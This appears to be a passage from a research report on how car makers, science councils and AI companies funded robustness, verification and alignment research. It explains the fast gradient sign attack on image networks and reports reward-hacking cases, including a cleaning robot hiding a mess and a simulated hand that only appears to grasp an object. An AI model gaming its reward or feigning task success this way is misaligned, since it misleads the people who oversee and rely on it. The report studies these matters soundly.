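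The standard covers the whole life of an AI system. A manufacturer has to derive safety requirements for the system, manage and check its datasets, test it, analyse its errors and collect data from cars on the road. The manufacturer also has to re-evaluate the assurance argument periodically and consider how retraining affects the earlier approval.

The standard requires little of neural networks in particular. ISO considers it "not possible to provide detailed requirements" that would make the risk of every AI system acceptably low, because the applications differ so much and the technology changes so quickly. Instead, it offers principles for building an argument specific to each project. ISO also states in the scope that the document focuses on machine learning but not on the details of any one method, such as deep neural networks.

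A rule that every network must be locally robust for some fixed δ would be the kind of detailed requirement that ISO decided against. A manufacturer can still submit a robustness proof as evidence, but must explain why the chosen points and distance matter for the car. ISO recorded a proposal for a second part, "General requirements", as abandoned on 16 March 2026.

### Safe AI Engineering

The successor project, Safe AI Engineering, started in March 2025 and will run until February 2028. *Safe AI Engineering*, from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), gives a budget of €34.5 million, of which €17.2 million is public money. Like the earlier project, it has 24 partners and uses pedestrian detection as its test case. The researchers will work through three versions of the task, from static scenes to complicated moving traffic.

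Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe AI Engineering* lists Mercedes-Benz, Porsche, Opel, Bosch and Volkswagen's software company Cariad as partners, along with Germany's federal highway research institute and TÜV AI.Lab, which belongs to the country's technical inspection companies. The partners want to help the authorities that approve vehicles, so they need a method that an outside examiner can follow.

The part of the project called the "formal underpinning" of the safety argument is mainly about the argument itself, not about proving that a network's label stays the same. Fraunhofer IKS wants to write safety requirements as contracts between components, calculate how far each contract is fulfilled and show how much confidence the whole argument deserves. This addresses the gap researchers found when they tried to combine different kinds of evidence. By the start of December 2026, the project had completed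 21 of its 36 months. Fraunhofer IKS and DLR describe the method as a goal and do not report results for it.

### Toyota and NNV

Some car companies paid for research on proofs. Ford supported Marabou, a verification program, and Toyota supported the Vanderbilt University laboratory that created another, NNV.

NNV follows a whole set of inputs through a network at once. It describes the set as a "star", which consists of a centre, some directions, and limits on how far a point may lie from the centre in those directions. In the toy network from the first section, the square around (0.6, 0.4) with δ = 0.05 contains every point (0.6 + 0.05a, 0.4 + 0.05b) for which a and b lie between −1 and 1. Label A's lead over B was x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.5, which becomes

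0.3 + 0.05a − 0.1b.

The smallest possible lead is 0.15, at a = −1 and b = 1, which matches the earlier calculation. If a ReLU is on for some points in the set and off for others, NNV can split the set in two, which is exact but may produce a huge number of pieces. It can also continue with one slightly larger set, which is faster but may leave the question undecided.

The same technique works for a network that controls a vehicle. *NNV* (2020) reports a test of adaptive cruise control, in which a network had to keep a safe distance from the car in front. Using a simple linear model of the car's motion, the program proved that the distance stayed safe if the leading car started at 27 to 29 metres per second, but found the controller unsafe for starting speeds of 24 to 27. With a more realistic nonlinear model, the controller was unsafe over the whole range from 24 to 29. A safety proof for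 a vehicle therefore depends on an accurate model of how the vehicle moves. Keeping a safe distance, like avoiding collisions in ACAS Xu, is a closed-loop property, much broader than local robustness.

Vanderbilt University's *NNV Design Studio* credits DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme with part of the funding. In the biography that opens his October 2025 CV, Taylor Johnson, who heads the laboratory, lists Toyota with DARPA, the Air Force, the NSF and others as sponsors of research worth about $34.5 million in total. He does not break this sum down there or say when each sponsor began. In a set of slides, Johnson again names Toyota beside DARPA without dates. These lists confirm that Toyota supported the laboratory, but not that its support began after DARPA's or paid for NNV in particular.

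Toyota's work with Hoang-Dung Tran is easier to follow. Tran is Johnson's former doctoral student and the first author of the 2020 NNV paper. Toyota's *Safe, Secure, Reliable* presents six papers from 2023 by its North American researchers. Two of them, written with Tran, are about verification with stars. None of the six has robustness in its title. Most are about control systems, for example how a car can merge onto a highway with acceptable risk.

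Toyota employed three of the seven people who wrote the paper on Tran's newer program, StarV. *StarV* (Tran, Choi and colleagues) reports that the program can prove local robustness for a large image network when up to 3,000 pixels change. The program can also calculate the probability that a system will break a safety requirement, including requirements about timing, and the paper gives learned cruise control and emergency braking as uses. A manufacturer that needs to argue that a risk is low enough can use a probability more easily than a yes-or-no robustness proof.

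Public money also paid for this line of research. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Tran's verification tool to make autonomous vehicles safer and smarter* (2023) reports an NSF grant of $529,041. The University of Florida's staff profile *Dung Tran* lists several NSF grants and a research agreement with Toyota for 2026, but doesn't give the agreement's amount or subject.

*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026), which describes the latest version of NNV, acknowledges the NSF, DARPA and the US Department of Energy, but not Toyota. This version can also check properties that have little to do with cars, such as whether a decision like a loan approval would stay the same if a sensitive attribute of the applicant were different. For one small network, it certified 89% of cases when the other inputs were fixed, and 22% when the check covered all inputs within a distance of 0.10.

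### Provable robustness or "safe enough"

Bosch is a good test of what car companies wanted because it had reasons to pay for both attacks that measure robustness and certified robustness, which means proofs of local robustness. The Bosch Forschungsstiftung, a research foundation, was among the funders of *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, which measured robustness by attacking networks. Whether Bosch also funded certified robustness is unconfirmed.

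Bosch's interest in assurance cases is better documented. In 2019, the year KI Absicherung began, Burton, Gauerhof and three colleagues argued that machine learning in automated driving needs a convincing assurance case. Three of the five worked for Bosch. The project's public money therefore went to an approach that Bosch, one of its partners, was already pursuing.

Porsche similarly chose to study how to justify a learned function that doesn't use a neural network, which avoids having to explain an opaque model first. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Chassis Control Functions*, Burton, Kurzidem and colleagues worked with three Porsche engineers on an assurance case for a system that controls a car's chassis. They stress that it helped to choose a learning method people could understand. A manufacturer that can choose a simpler model may not need a program like Marabou.

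Most of the car-related funding with a known amount went to the broader notion of safety. The two German projects have a combined budget of €75.5 million, and both treat robustness as one part of a larger argument. Toyota's and Ford's payments for verification research may have been substantial, but the amounts are unknown, so we cannot compare funding for the two approaches exactly. Even Toyota's researchers were mostly interested in how a whole system behaves over time.

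This preference probably came more from the industry's responsibilities than from the funders' taste in research. A car maker is responsible for the whole vehicle, and the industry's safety standards already required it to justify the remaining risk. A proof about small changes to an image addresses only a small part of that risk. Car industry funding therefore does not explain why local robustness became so popular, and in Germany it led researchers towards other questions.

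The semantic gap resembles the specification problem in alignment research, but the German projects fixed the network's task in advance, so researchers did not have to ask whether a pedestrian detector had the right goal. The car industry did help fund some of the early research on value alignment by sponsoring a university centre, the Berkeley Deep Drive Center.

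## What national science councils paid for

A mobile robotics grant from Britain's engineering research council, EPSRC, supported one of the first programs to check local robustness on large image networks. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, by Xiaowei Huang, Marta Kwiatkowska, Sen Wang and Min Wu, all at the University of Oxford, acknowledged the grant. The paper first appeared shortly before Reluplex.

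Huang and colleagues wrote that image classification tasks "do not have a formal specification in the usual sense". Ideally, a network would give every image the label a person would give it, but nobody can write this as a formula. They therefore defined a network's decision on a single image as safe if the label stays the same throughout a region the user chooses around that image.

### Searching the region around an image

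If pixel values can vary continuously, the region contains infinitely many points. Huang and colleagues made the search finite by discretising the region, which means changing the values only in fixed steps. This suits digital images, which store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. The user picks a set of "manipulations", each of which raises or lowers some of the values by one step. The program applies them in every possible sequence until it leaves the region, checking the label as it goes. If the steps are small enough that the label cannot change undetected between neighbouring points, the search either finds an adversarial example or proves that there is none.

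Even a finite search can take too long to complete. A handwritten digit in MNIST, a standard collection of test images, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. If each pixel could keep its value or move one step up or down, there would be 3⁷⁸⁴ images to check. The researchers therefore divided the values into groups, which they called features, and assumed that the groups were independent. Checking each group separately is valid only if that assumption holds. For example, 20 values with two settings each have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, but splitting them into four independent groups of five leaves only 4 × 2⁵ = 128 to check.

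The program also works through the network layer by layer. It translates the region at one layer into a region at the next, and chooses steps there that are meant to be at least as fine. When values in a deeper layer lead to a wrong label, it calculates backwards to find an image that would produce them, and discards the result if no such image exists. If it finds no wrong label in any layer, it reports that the decision is safe.

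Huang and colleagues demonstrated this on a small network that classifies points as above or below a curve. They chose the point (3.59, 1.11) and a region extending one unit in each direction. In the input layer, the program checked the point and eight others around it, each a full step away. All nine had the same label, even though the label changed elsewhere in the region. The program then moved to the first hidden layer, varied the values of two of its 20 nodes, and found a point with the other label that the coarse search of the inputs had missed.

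They also tested four kinds of image network, running everything on a laptop.

| Images | Parameters in the network | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 600,810 | For most images, changing at most 100 values in the first layer changed the label; each search took up to several minutes |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1,250,858 | Finding an adversarial example took between a few seconds and 20 minutes |
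| German traffic signs (GTSRB) | Not stated | A stop sign became a speed limit of 30 after about 20 minutes, with 79% confidence |
| Large colour photographs (ImageNet) | 138,357,544 | One street sign became a "bird house" after changes to 0.2% of the values in the second layer; another kept its label after 20,000 changes |

The digit network had 630,016 ReLUs, compared with 300 in each of the aircraft networks that Reluplex checked, although Reluplex could handle a wider range of properties.

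The program was no better than existing attacks at finding adversarial examples. On 500 digit images, it succeeded 98% of the time when it could change up to 450 values. At some settings, two older attacks reached 97.2% and 99%, and the more successful one needed much smaller changes. The program's advantage was its guarantee, which was narrower in practice than in theory. The proof requires steps small enough that no change of label can be missed between them, and the researchers acknowledged that computing such steps was impractical. When the program declared digit images safe, it had varied at most 40 of the 21,632 values in the first layer.

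### A grant for better robots

According to The Engineer's *UK research aims for pervasive mobile robotics*, the grant behind this research, EP/M019918/1, was worth £5 million, and the partners included Nissan, Network Rail and BP. The applicants' summary, Oxford Robotics Institute's *Mobile Autonomy*, describes robots that are cheap, durable and safe enough for transport, farming, warehouses and defence. The applicants said the work was "not a pure curiosity-led research programme" and noted that robotics was on a list of Britain's "Eight Great Technologies". They tied parts of the work to "flagships", each with a demonstration programme and a physical robot, such as a self-driving car.

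The University of Oxford's *Mobile Autonomy Programme Grant* describes the safety, trust and integrity theme of the grant that Kwiatkowska led with three other professors. The researchers promised a way to guarantee that a robot meets its stated design objectives, which could range from safety to energy use. Eventually, they wanted to generate a robot's software directly from numerical specifications, so that it would be correct from the start. Their examples were parking software that does not crash and a rescue robot that can precisely locate a victim.

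The paper by Huang and colleagues covered only a small part of this plan. They checked already-trained networks, without a robot, and asked a yes-or-no question about each image. They did not generate software from a specification, because they started from the problem that none existed. The paper still fits the grant, because a car that misreads a stop sign is unsafe and a rescue robot has to recognise what its camera sees.

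Neither Oxford summary mentions neural networks or adversarial examples among the aims. The publications on the safety theme's page aren't about these topics either. Two are about how a robot works out its own movement from a camera and other sensors, and one is about how soft objects change shape. EPSRC appears to have paid for research on safe and useful robots in general, and the researchers chose to spend some of the money on local robustness.

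### How councils steer research

Science councils rely more on the judgment of other researchers than on numerical targets like those in GARD. *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a call for proposals from the US National Science Foundation, describes the agency's usual procedure. A programme officer, who is a scientist, engineer or educator, usually sends each proposal to between three and ten outside experts. Applicants may suggest reviewers or name people they would rather avoid. The officer considers the reviews and makes a recommendation to a division director. Successful applicants report once a year.

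NSF reviewers judge every proposal on its "intellectual merit", meaning its potential to advance knowledge, and its "broader impacts", meaning its potential to benefit society. NSF's examples of broader impacts include better science education, national security and economic competitiveness, so applicants have many options. In one verification grant, NSF paid researchers to search for versions of a network that were both accurate and easy to verify. The researchers also promised an annual "Rising Stars" day for under-represented scholars in the field. An applicant can therefore meet part of the broader impacts criterion through outreach, without changing the research.

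Peer review may still have favoured established topics, even if no official intended it to. NSF chooses reviewers who are experts in the fields a proposal covers. Specialists in verification can readily judge whether a faster algorithm would be an advance, but in the 2010s there were far fewer experts on whether a machine has the right goal. NSF keeps its reviews confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether reviewers marked down proposals about goals.

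Other NSF grants for verification have similarly broad abstracts. Two are on CPS-VO, a website for researchers who study computer-controlled machines. *Scalable Formal Verification of ANN controlled Cyber-Physical Systems* promises tools for checking the networks that steer ground and aerial vehicles. It identifies the number of neurons and the complexity of the physical motion as the main obstacles. In *Verified AI in Cyber-Physical Systems through Input Quantization*, Stanley Bak, who later helped create Vibecheck, argues that performing better 99.9% of the time may not be good enough for a machine that can hurt someone. The title suggests that, like Huang and colleagues, he would round the inputs to leave a limited number of cases to check. UC Santa Barbara's *Bultan and Ding* (2021) announces $750,000 over four years for "scalable and quantitative" verification, and mentions "socially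 sensitive" uses as well as dangerous ones.

These applicants started from a risky use and proposed to make verification practical for it. They described their aim as safety or dependability, which could include both local robustness and avoiding collisions. NSF also funded research specifically on adversarial examples. It lists four papers under award 1909235, all on attacks or defences against them. In one, the researchers showed that a defence based on random changes to images was much weaker than earlier tests had suggested. Their new attack reduced the defence's accuracy by 83%, compared with 19% for the usual attack.

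NSF therefore supported robustness research without limiting researchers to that topic. This is consistent with Popp and his colleagues' finding that NSF's general calls shifted energy scientists' research less than ARPA-E did.

### The Safe Learning-Enabled Systems call

In February 2023, NSF issued a more directive call with Open Philanthropy and its partner, Good Ventures. The programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES), was to spend $20 million over two years on systems with machine learning components. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme. It classed the grant under potential risks from advanced AI and described the aim as finding ways to "guarantee the safety of machine learning systems".

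The two philanthropies had little formal control over the awards. NSF ran the peer review and made the decisions, while the philanthropies could observe the process and read anonymized reviews. Their employees could not take part in any proposal. However, the philanthropies issued the call with NSF, so they may have influenced its wording.

In its call for proposals, NSF listed "competently achieving unintended objectives" as a dangerous behaviour, which would cover the dirt-dumping robot vacuum cleaner. It also mentioned unjustified confidence in unfamiliar conditions, and methods for inspecting a network's internal logic to find behaviour that tests had missed.

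Every applicant had to do six things:

- describe the learned components and explain why they suited the system
- state in plain English what safety meant for the whole system, in mathematical or empirical terms
- explain why this kind of safety was critical
- identify the conditions in the environment under which it would hold
- provide at least partly automated techniques for establishing how far the system was safe
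- test those techniques rigorously, through simulation, prototypes and real systems.

A team working on a delivery robot, for example, might claim that it will stay at least a metre from pedestrians on 99.9% of trips, as long as the pavement is dry and the camera is clean. The team would need a way to estimate that percentage and a plan for checking the estimate on a robot. A proof that the camera's network is locally robust could support the claim but would not be enough by itself, because NSF wanted evidence about the whole system. NSF warned that a guarantee for all possible inputs might be impossible, and expected many guarantees to rest on realistic but pessimistic test conditions instead.

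NSF's call listed robustness among the acceptable notions of safety but excluded research on securing systems against adversaries. DARPA's GARD programme had focused on defending against adversaries. A project on stickers that fool a car's camera therefore suited GARD, while a project on how the camera performs in rain suited NSF's call.

These rules suited some research on goals better than others. A team could propose to measure how often a robot pursues an unintended objective, since NSF accepted empirical evidence, but a team trying to work out what the objective should be would have found it harder to state a precise safety claim at the start. NSF offered up to $800,000 for smaller projects and up to $1.5 million for larger ones, which had to include experiments on an actual system. That requirement probably suited laboratories that already had robots or vehicles.

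### What the programme funded

For the first round, NSF announced 11 projects worth $10.9 million in total. They fall into four broad groups by subject.

| Main subject | Projects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring systems and adapting to unfamiliar conditions | 5 | A supervisor that watches a car or home robot and intervenes when necessary (Princeton) |
| Safe learning by trial and error | 2 | Learning with mathematical and empirical safety guarantees (Pennsylvania) |
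| Stress tests and safety assessment | 2 | Rare but realistic scenarios that make self-driving software fail (Virginia) |
| Generative AI | 2 | Checks that keep systems like ChatGPT to their intended behaviour (Harvard) |

Only the two projects on generative AI had stated aims that came close to studying a system's goals and values. Harvard's researchers wanted theoretical assurances that a system would not stray from its intended behaviour. A team from UCLA and the University of Illinois planned to assess the safety of AI programs and provide assurance of their behaviour. NSF expected this work to help "align AI systems with human values and societal norms", but listed that aim alongside preventing bias and building public trust.

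Most of the others were limited to physical safety. Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* describes a project shared with the University of Nebraska–Lincoln, where Hoang-Dung Tran worked on verification. The researchers define safety as meeting the whole system's requirements, such as not hitting cars, bicycles or pedestrians. This definition goes well beyond local robustness, but someone still has to supply the requirements.

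At least two awards from 2024 funded research closer to the question of what people want from a system. Adams (2024) reports in *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models* that Han Zhao and Tong Zhang at the University of Illinois received $800,000 for research on large language models. One of the project's three parts, "Alignment Safety", is about matching a model's answers to users' objectives, particularly by avoiding false or misleading statements. The other two are about unfamiliar situations and logical consistency. Zhao and Zhang wanted measures of safety that a computer could calculate from a model's output, because human judgments vary and take time to collect. Such measures may not reveal what the model is trying to achieve.

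The other award, worth $1,499,417, was for robots that help older people stay in their homes. The University of New Hampshire's *Learning Safe Policy from Human Demonstrations to Support Robot-Assisted Aging-in-Place* describes a robot that learns from people's demonstrations. This can save designers from writing every requirement in advance, although the robot may still learn the wrong lesson from them.

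### The researchers who received the money

In February 2025, many of the grantees met other AI safety researchers at the University of Pennsylvania. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) notes that most SLES investigators came from control theory, formal methods or the study of computer-controlled machines. The organisers invited specialists in machine learning theory and language models to broaden the discussion. The programme seems to have drawn mainly on people who already worked on guarantees for physical systems, even though a quarter of its planned budget matched a grant from a philanthropy concerned about advanced AI. Both funders had asked for guarantees, so the researchers' backgrounds do not show that they ignored what the funders wanted.

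The participants divided safety into three kinds, which concerned the state of the system, adversaries, and the people who deal with the system. They placed robustness to adversarial changes in the adversarial kind and criticised much of the work on it as narrow and artificial, because disturbances in practice come from rain, fog or deliberate changes to a scene. They also wrote that moral concerns had received too little study.

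Their proposed agenda still depended heavily on specifications. They suggested, for example, making AI agents trustworthy by formally verifying that they follow predefined rules. They also asked how to write context-dependent safety requirements that a computer can analyse. They argued that companies give safety a lower priority because it is hard to make money from, so governments should pay academics to study it. The participants clearly stood to benefit from this argument, but it would also apply to research on goals.

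Daniel Brown of the University of Utah, who attended the workshop, addressed goals more directly. Brown (2025), in *High-Confidence Guarantees for Safe Reward and Policy Learning Under Uncertainty*, begins with the difficulty of specifying an objective. He wants a robot to learn the objective from human feedback, with a limit on how badly it is likely to perform if it has learned the wrong one. He also proposes "unit tests" for alignment, modelled on the short automatic checks that programmers run on their code. Research on goals can therefore produce the kind of precise claim that NSF required. Brown's slides do not name a grant, and the workshop was open to researchers without SLES money, so his attendance is not evidence that the programme paid for this work.

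NSF now lists SLES as archived. The call had only two deadlines, in May 2023 and January 2024, but some of the research continues. Arizona State University's $750,000 share of a first-round project, *Safe Distributional-Reinforcement-Learning-Enabled Systems*, is scheduled to end in September 2027.

NSF has also funded alignment research outside the programme. It awarded $599,969 for *Characterizing the Meaning of Human Preferences for AI Alignment*. The abstract argues that future systems will have to demonstrate that their goals and behaviour consistently reflect what their users intend. Another award, *OPENALIGN*, funds work on aligning language models with human values when information about people's preferences is scarce, unreliable or changing.

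## What company laboratories chose to study

Google researchers had published two papers on adversarial examples by the end of 2014, more than two years before DARPA announced Assured Autonomy. Company laboratories also produced some of the best-known early research on goals. Their researchers received salaries and did not have to win a grant for each project, so they could study either subject without waiting for a call for proposals.

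### Two papers from Google

Szegedy and colleagues found their adversarial examples through a slow search that solved an optimisation problem for each image. They suggested that these examples could make networks more accurate. When they kept mixing new ones into the training of a small digit-reading network, its error rate on unfamiliar digits fell below 1.2%, compared with about 1.3% for the best standard technique they mentioned.

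They also sketched a way to rule out adversarial examples. For each layer of a network, they calculated a limit on how much the layer can magnify a change in its input. Multiplying these limits gives a limit for the whole network, and if it is small enough, no slight change to the input can alter the label. For a well-known image network, the limits for the eight layers ranged from 2.75 to 11. Their product is about 790,000, which is far too high to guarantee anything useful. Still, researchers at Google were thinking about guarantees three years before Reluplex.

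A year later, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced a much faster attack. They also argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like simple weighted sums, whereas earlier explanations had blamed the networks' extreme irregularity. If every one of n inputs to a weighted sum changes by ε in the worst direction, the total changes by εmn, where m is the average size of the weights. With ε = 0.01 and m = 0.5, the total changes by 0.01 when there are two inputs and by 3.92 when there are 784, the number of pixels in a standard digit image. Changes too small to see in any one pixel can therefore add up to a large change in the total.

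Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, adds this change to the input x:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

J is the loss that training is meant to reduce. It is high when a network with weights θ gives the correct label y a low score. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives the rate at which the loss rises as each input value increases. The method uses only the signs of these rates, so it moves every input value by exactly ε in the direction that raises the loss.

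In the toy network from the first section, label A's lead over B near the point (0.6, 0.4) was x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.5. The loss rises as this lead shrinks, so its gradient is negative for x₁ and positive for x₂. With ε = 0.15, the method moves the point to (0.6 − 0.15, 0.4 + 0.15) = (0.45, 0.55), where B leads by 0.50 to 0.35. The verification calculation found the same worst corner. One step was enough because the lead is a weighted sum throughout the square. In a larger network the method is an approximation, so failing to find an adversarial example doesn't prove that none exists.

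On digit images with pixel values from 0 to 1, one kind of network misread 89.4% of digits altered with an ε of 0.25. After training on altered digits, it misread 17.9%. Its error rate on unaltered digits also fell, from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger version did slightly better still. The abstract reports the improvement on unaltered digits but not the much larger gain in resistance to attack. In 2014, even the researchers closest to the problem presented adversarial training partly as a way to make networks more accurate.

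Like the 2013 paper, the second paper names no outside funder. Its three researchers all worked at Google and thanked only colleagues and the developers of three software packages. Two of the packages came from a university laboratory in Montreal, so public money may have helped indirectly. Some of the university researchers on the 2013 paper may also have had grants they did not mention. Still, DARPA, the NSF and the German government began their programmes on the safety of learned systems only after Google employees had helped start the subject.

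Google's salaries were also funding, and managers could have asked for this research, but neither paper indicates that they did. For *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (2016), Work interviewed 12 machine learning researchers about moving between universities and companies. One felt less pressure on the direction of research in industry, because academics constantly needed publications to support their next grant application. Another said that companies "very much encouraged" research that suited them. An academic described a less direct influence, saying that reviewers had started to expect experiments on Atari video games, which Google DeepMind had made popular. A company can thus affect the research of people it does not pay, much as the aircraft networks affected research on verification. Work found the interviewees through one another's recommendations, and the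 dissertation does not cover their choice of safety topics.

### Early company research on goals

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, tried to turn general worries about AI accidents into problems for experiments. It used an imaginary cleaning robot to illustrate five of them:

- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
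- Reward hacking: it earns its reward without doing the job, for instance by covering a mess so that it no longer sees one.
- Scalable oversight: it has to learn what people want although they can check only a little of its work.
- Safe exploration: it should experiment with mopping, but never put a wet mop into an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: it learned to clean offices and now has to work safely in a factory.

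The first three concern the robot's objective. The last is related to robustness but broader, since a factory differs from an office by much more than a slight change in pixel values. Researchers at the companies therefore had one agenda that covered both subjects, with suggested experiments for each.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and four colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, addressed the oversight problem. Their method replaces a written objective with human judgments:

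1. A program attempts a task, and a person watches two short clips of its behaviour and picks the better one.
2. A second network, the reward model, learns to score behaviour in a way that predicts these choices.
3. The program learns to behave in ways that score highly, and the person judges new clips.

If the reward model gives the two clips total scores of r₁ and r₂, it predicts that the person will prefer the first with probability

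e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂).

If two clips have scores of 2 and 1, the predicted probability that a person will prefer the first is about 0.73. If the person picks the second, training narrows or reverses the gap between the scores. The researchers used about 900 such comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define in a formula.

The method trains a system to do what looks right to the person judging it, which may differ from what that person wants. OpenAI described a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to grasp it.

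OpenAI later used learning from human feedback to make language models follow instructions, and then to train ChatGPT. A language model without such training mainly continues whatever text it receives. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) describes this method as one that began in safety research and whose largest benefit to companies is a more helpful product. That benefit came about five years after the first paper, and OpenAI was still a non-profit when its researchers did the original work. Sales are therefore a poor explanation for why the research began, though they may explain why companies invested so heavily in the method afterwards.

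Adversarial examples attracted more academics at first, perhaps partly because they were easier to start studying. A student could try the fast gradient sign method with a trained network, public images and one extra calculation per image. To study learning from preferences, a researcher needed people to judge clips and a program that could learn by trial and error, and such programs were difficult to get working.

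### What three AI companies published from 2022 to 2024

Delaney and colleagues collected 80 papers on making AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse, all published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. They assigned each paper to one of eleven categories, two of which had no papers. They also considered whether each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, help it deal with regulation or make its products more useful.

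| Category | Papers | Share | Main incentive or obstacle for a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | 39% | More helpful products, fewer offensive answers |
| Interpretability (explaining a network's internal workings) | 19 | 24% | Indirect: better understanding of models, easier recruitment |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% | Fewer embarrassing failures, sales for high-stakes uses |
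| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% | Evidence for regulators and customers |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% | Remedies could make products less capable |
| Honesty | 3 | 4% | More reliable products, but some methods are still theoretical |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% | Distant benefits, since current methods work well |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | 3% | Help with privacy law and safety arguments |
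| Model organisms (small models built to misbehave) | 1 | 1% | Could cause alarm, new regulation or legal liability |
| Safety of several interacting systems | 0 | 0% | Unclear who would take the blame for a failure |
| Control of untrusted systems | 0 | 0% | Suggests that the company's own models have bad intentions |

Human feedback was the subject of three times as many papers as robustness. Robustness had come to include stopping users from tricking a chatbot into helping them build weapons.

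The table mostly fits the idea that companies study what benefits them, but interpretability came second even though its commercial benefits are indirect. Anthropic wrote most of those papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that the company's values and history may explain this better than commercial incentives do. More honest models would clearly be better products, but only three papers studied honesty. The same three people sorted the papers and judged the incentives, so the fit is weaker evidence than a successful independent prediction would be.

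Some of the low numbers come from the search method. DeepMind had published Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation between AI systems, but the search missed it, partly because its title lacked the right keywords. Companies may also keep research secret because a paper on robustness can help attackers and a paper on human feedback can help competitors.

### Newer counts of safety research

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, used a larger sample of 9,439 papers on generative AI, written between January 2020 and March 2025 by researchers at five companies and six American universities. With the help of a language model, they classified 1,178 of the papers as safety and reliability research, of which 383 came from companies. Company researchers concentrated on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release. University researchers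 paid much more attention to bias.

Alignment had thus become a leading subject of company safety research. But Strauss and colleagues count all fine-tuning with human or AI feedback as alignment, including much of the ordinary work of turning a language model into a product. A paper on making a chatbot more polite could fall in the same category as one on detecting hidden goals.

A search of titles and abstracts for words connected with risks in actual use, such as medical settings, misinformation, persuasion and copyright, matched only 4% of the companies' generative AI papers and 6% of the universities' papers. Even if commercial interests suppressed these subjects at the companies, the similar figure for universities needs another explanation. University researchers may lack the necessary data, because the companies hold the records of how people use their systems.

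In the most recent large count, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a language model classified 55,794 papers from three leading machine learning conferences. The share about safety rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Adversarial robustness was the largest safety topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Over the whole period, 657 papers were on interpretability, 457 on alignment training and 298 on adversarial robustness.

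Robustness research was more dominant in earlier years than these figures show. The count includes only 26 safety papers from all three conferences in 2020, whereas Albert and colleagues found 91 papers on attacks and defences at that year's NeurIPS alone. The classifier was meant to identify papers on risks from advanced AI, and it evidently left out most research on ordinary image classifiers. Researchers from Google DeepMind wrote or co-wrote 107 of the safety papers, those from OpenAI 74 and those from Anthropic 51. The published results do not break down each company's papers by topic, so they do not show whether the companies led the move away from robustness or joined it.

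*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) estimated the share of each company's published research that was about safety by using a language model to classify the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 DeepMind papers. The share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell at Anthropic. Anthropic's share may have fallen because the company started to publish more about its products, rather than because it did less safety research.

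### Papers that large technology companies paid for

Companies also pay for research outside their own laboratories, as Intel did with Reluplex and some AI companies now do with alignment research. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch et al., 2025) used acknowledgments to identify such funding among 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences. Most of its comparisons cover 2018 to 2022, and it used another machine learning conference in place of NeurIPS, which was missing from its database. The share of papers with company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022.

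| Funding named in the paper | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations | Average age of the works cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 304 | 4.79 years |
| Public or non-profit only | 25,190 | 44 | 171 | 4.92 years |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 49 | 5.03 years |

The typical company-funded paper had nearly twice as many citations as the typical paper with other funding. Gnewuch and colleagues also report that 12% of company-funded papers had a high impact, compared with 4% and 2% in the other groups, but this comparison is unreliable because the citation threshold differed between groups. The percentages match each group's h-index (the largest number h for which h of its papers have at least h citations each) divided by its number of papers. The 12% therefore had at least 570 citations each, while the 4% had at least 893.

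The effect of funding on citations may also be small. Gnewuch and colleagues report a correlation of 0.133 between funding and citations and conclude that funding accounts for 13.3% of the variation in citations. That share is usually calculated by squaring the correlation, which gives less than 2%. Companies may also have supported researchers who were already well known.

Company-funded papers cited other company-funded papers about two percentage points more often than average, a tendency Gnewuch and colleagues call insularity. This tendency was even stronger in the other two groups. Company-funded papers also cited newer work than unfunded papers did, but only by about three months.

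None of this shows what companies wanted people to study. The closest evidence is that company-funded papers cited linguistics more often, while papers with public or non-profit money leaned more towards theory. These fields are too broad to separate work on local robustness from research on goals. Counting acknowledgments also misses salaries, so a paper like the one by Goodfellow and colleagues would count as unfunded. High citation numbers suggest that companies could influence a subject through researchers elsewhere who read and build on their papers, but studying that influence would require following individual topics.

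### Research that helps to sell products

Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have economic reasons not to investigate or publicise findings that could hurt sales or invite regulation. Delaney and colleagues add a legal reason, because a company that has documented a danger in its own product may be more likely to lose a negligence case after an accident. They also warn that companies may design safety tests that are too easy to pass.

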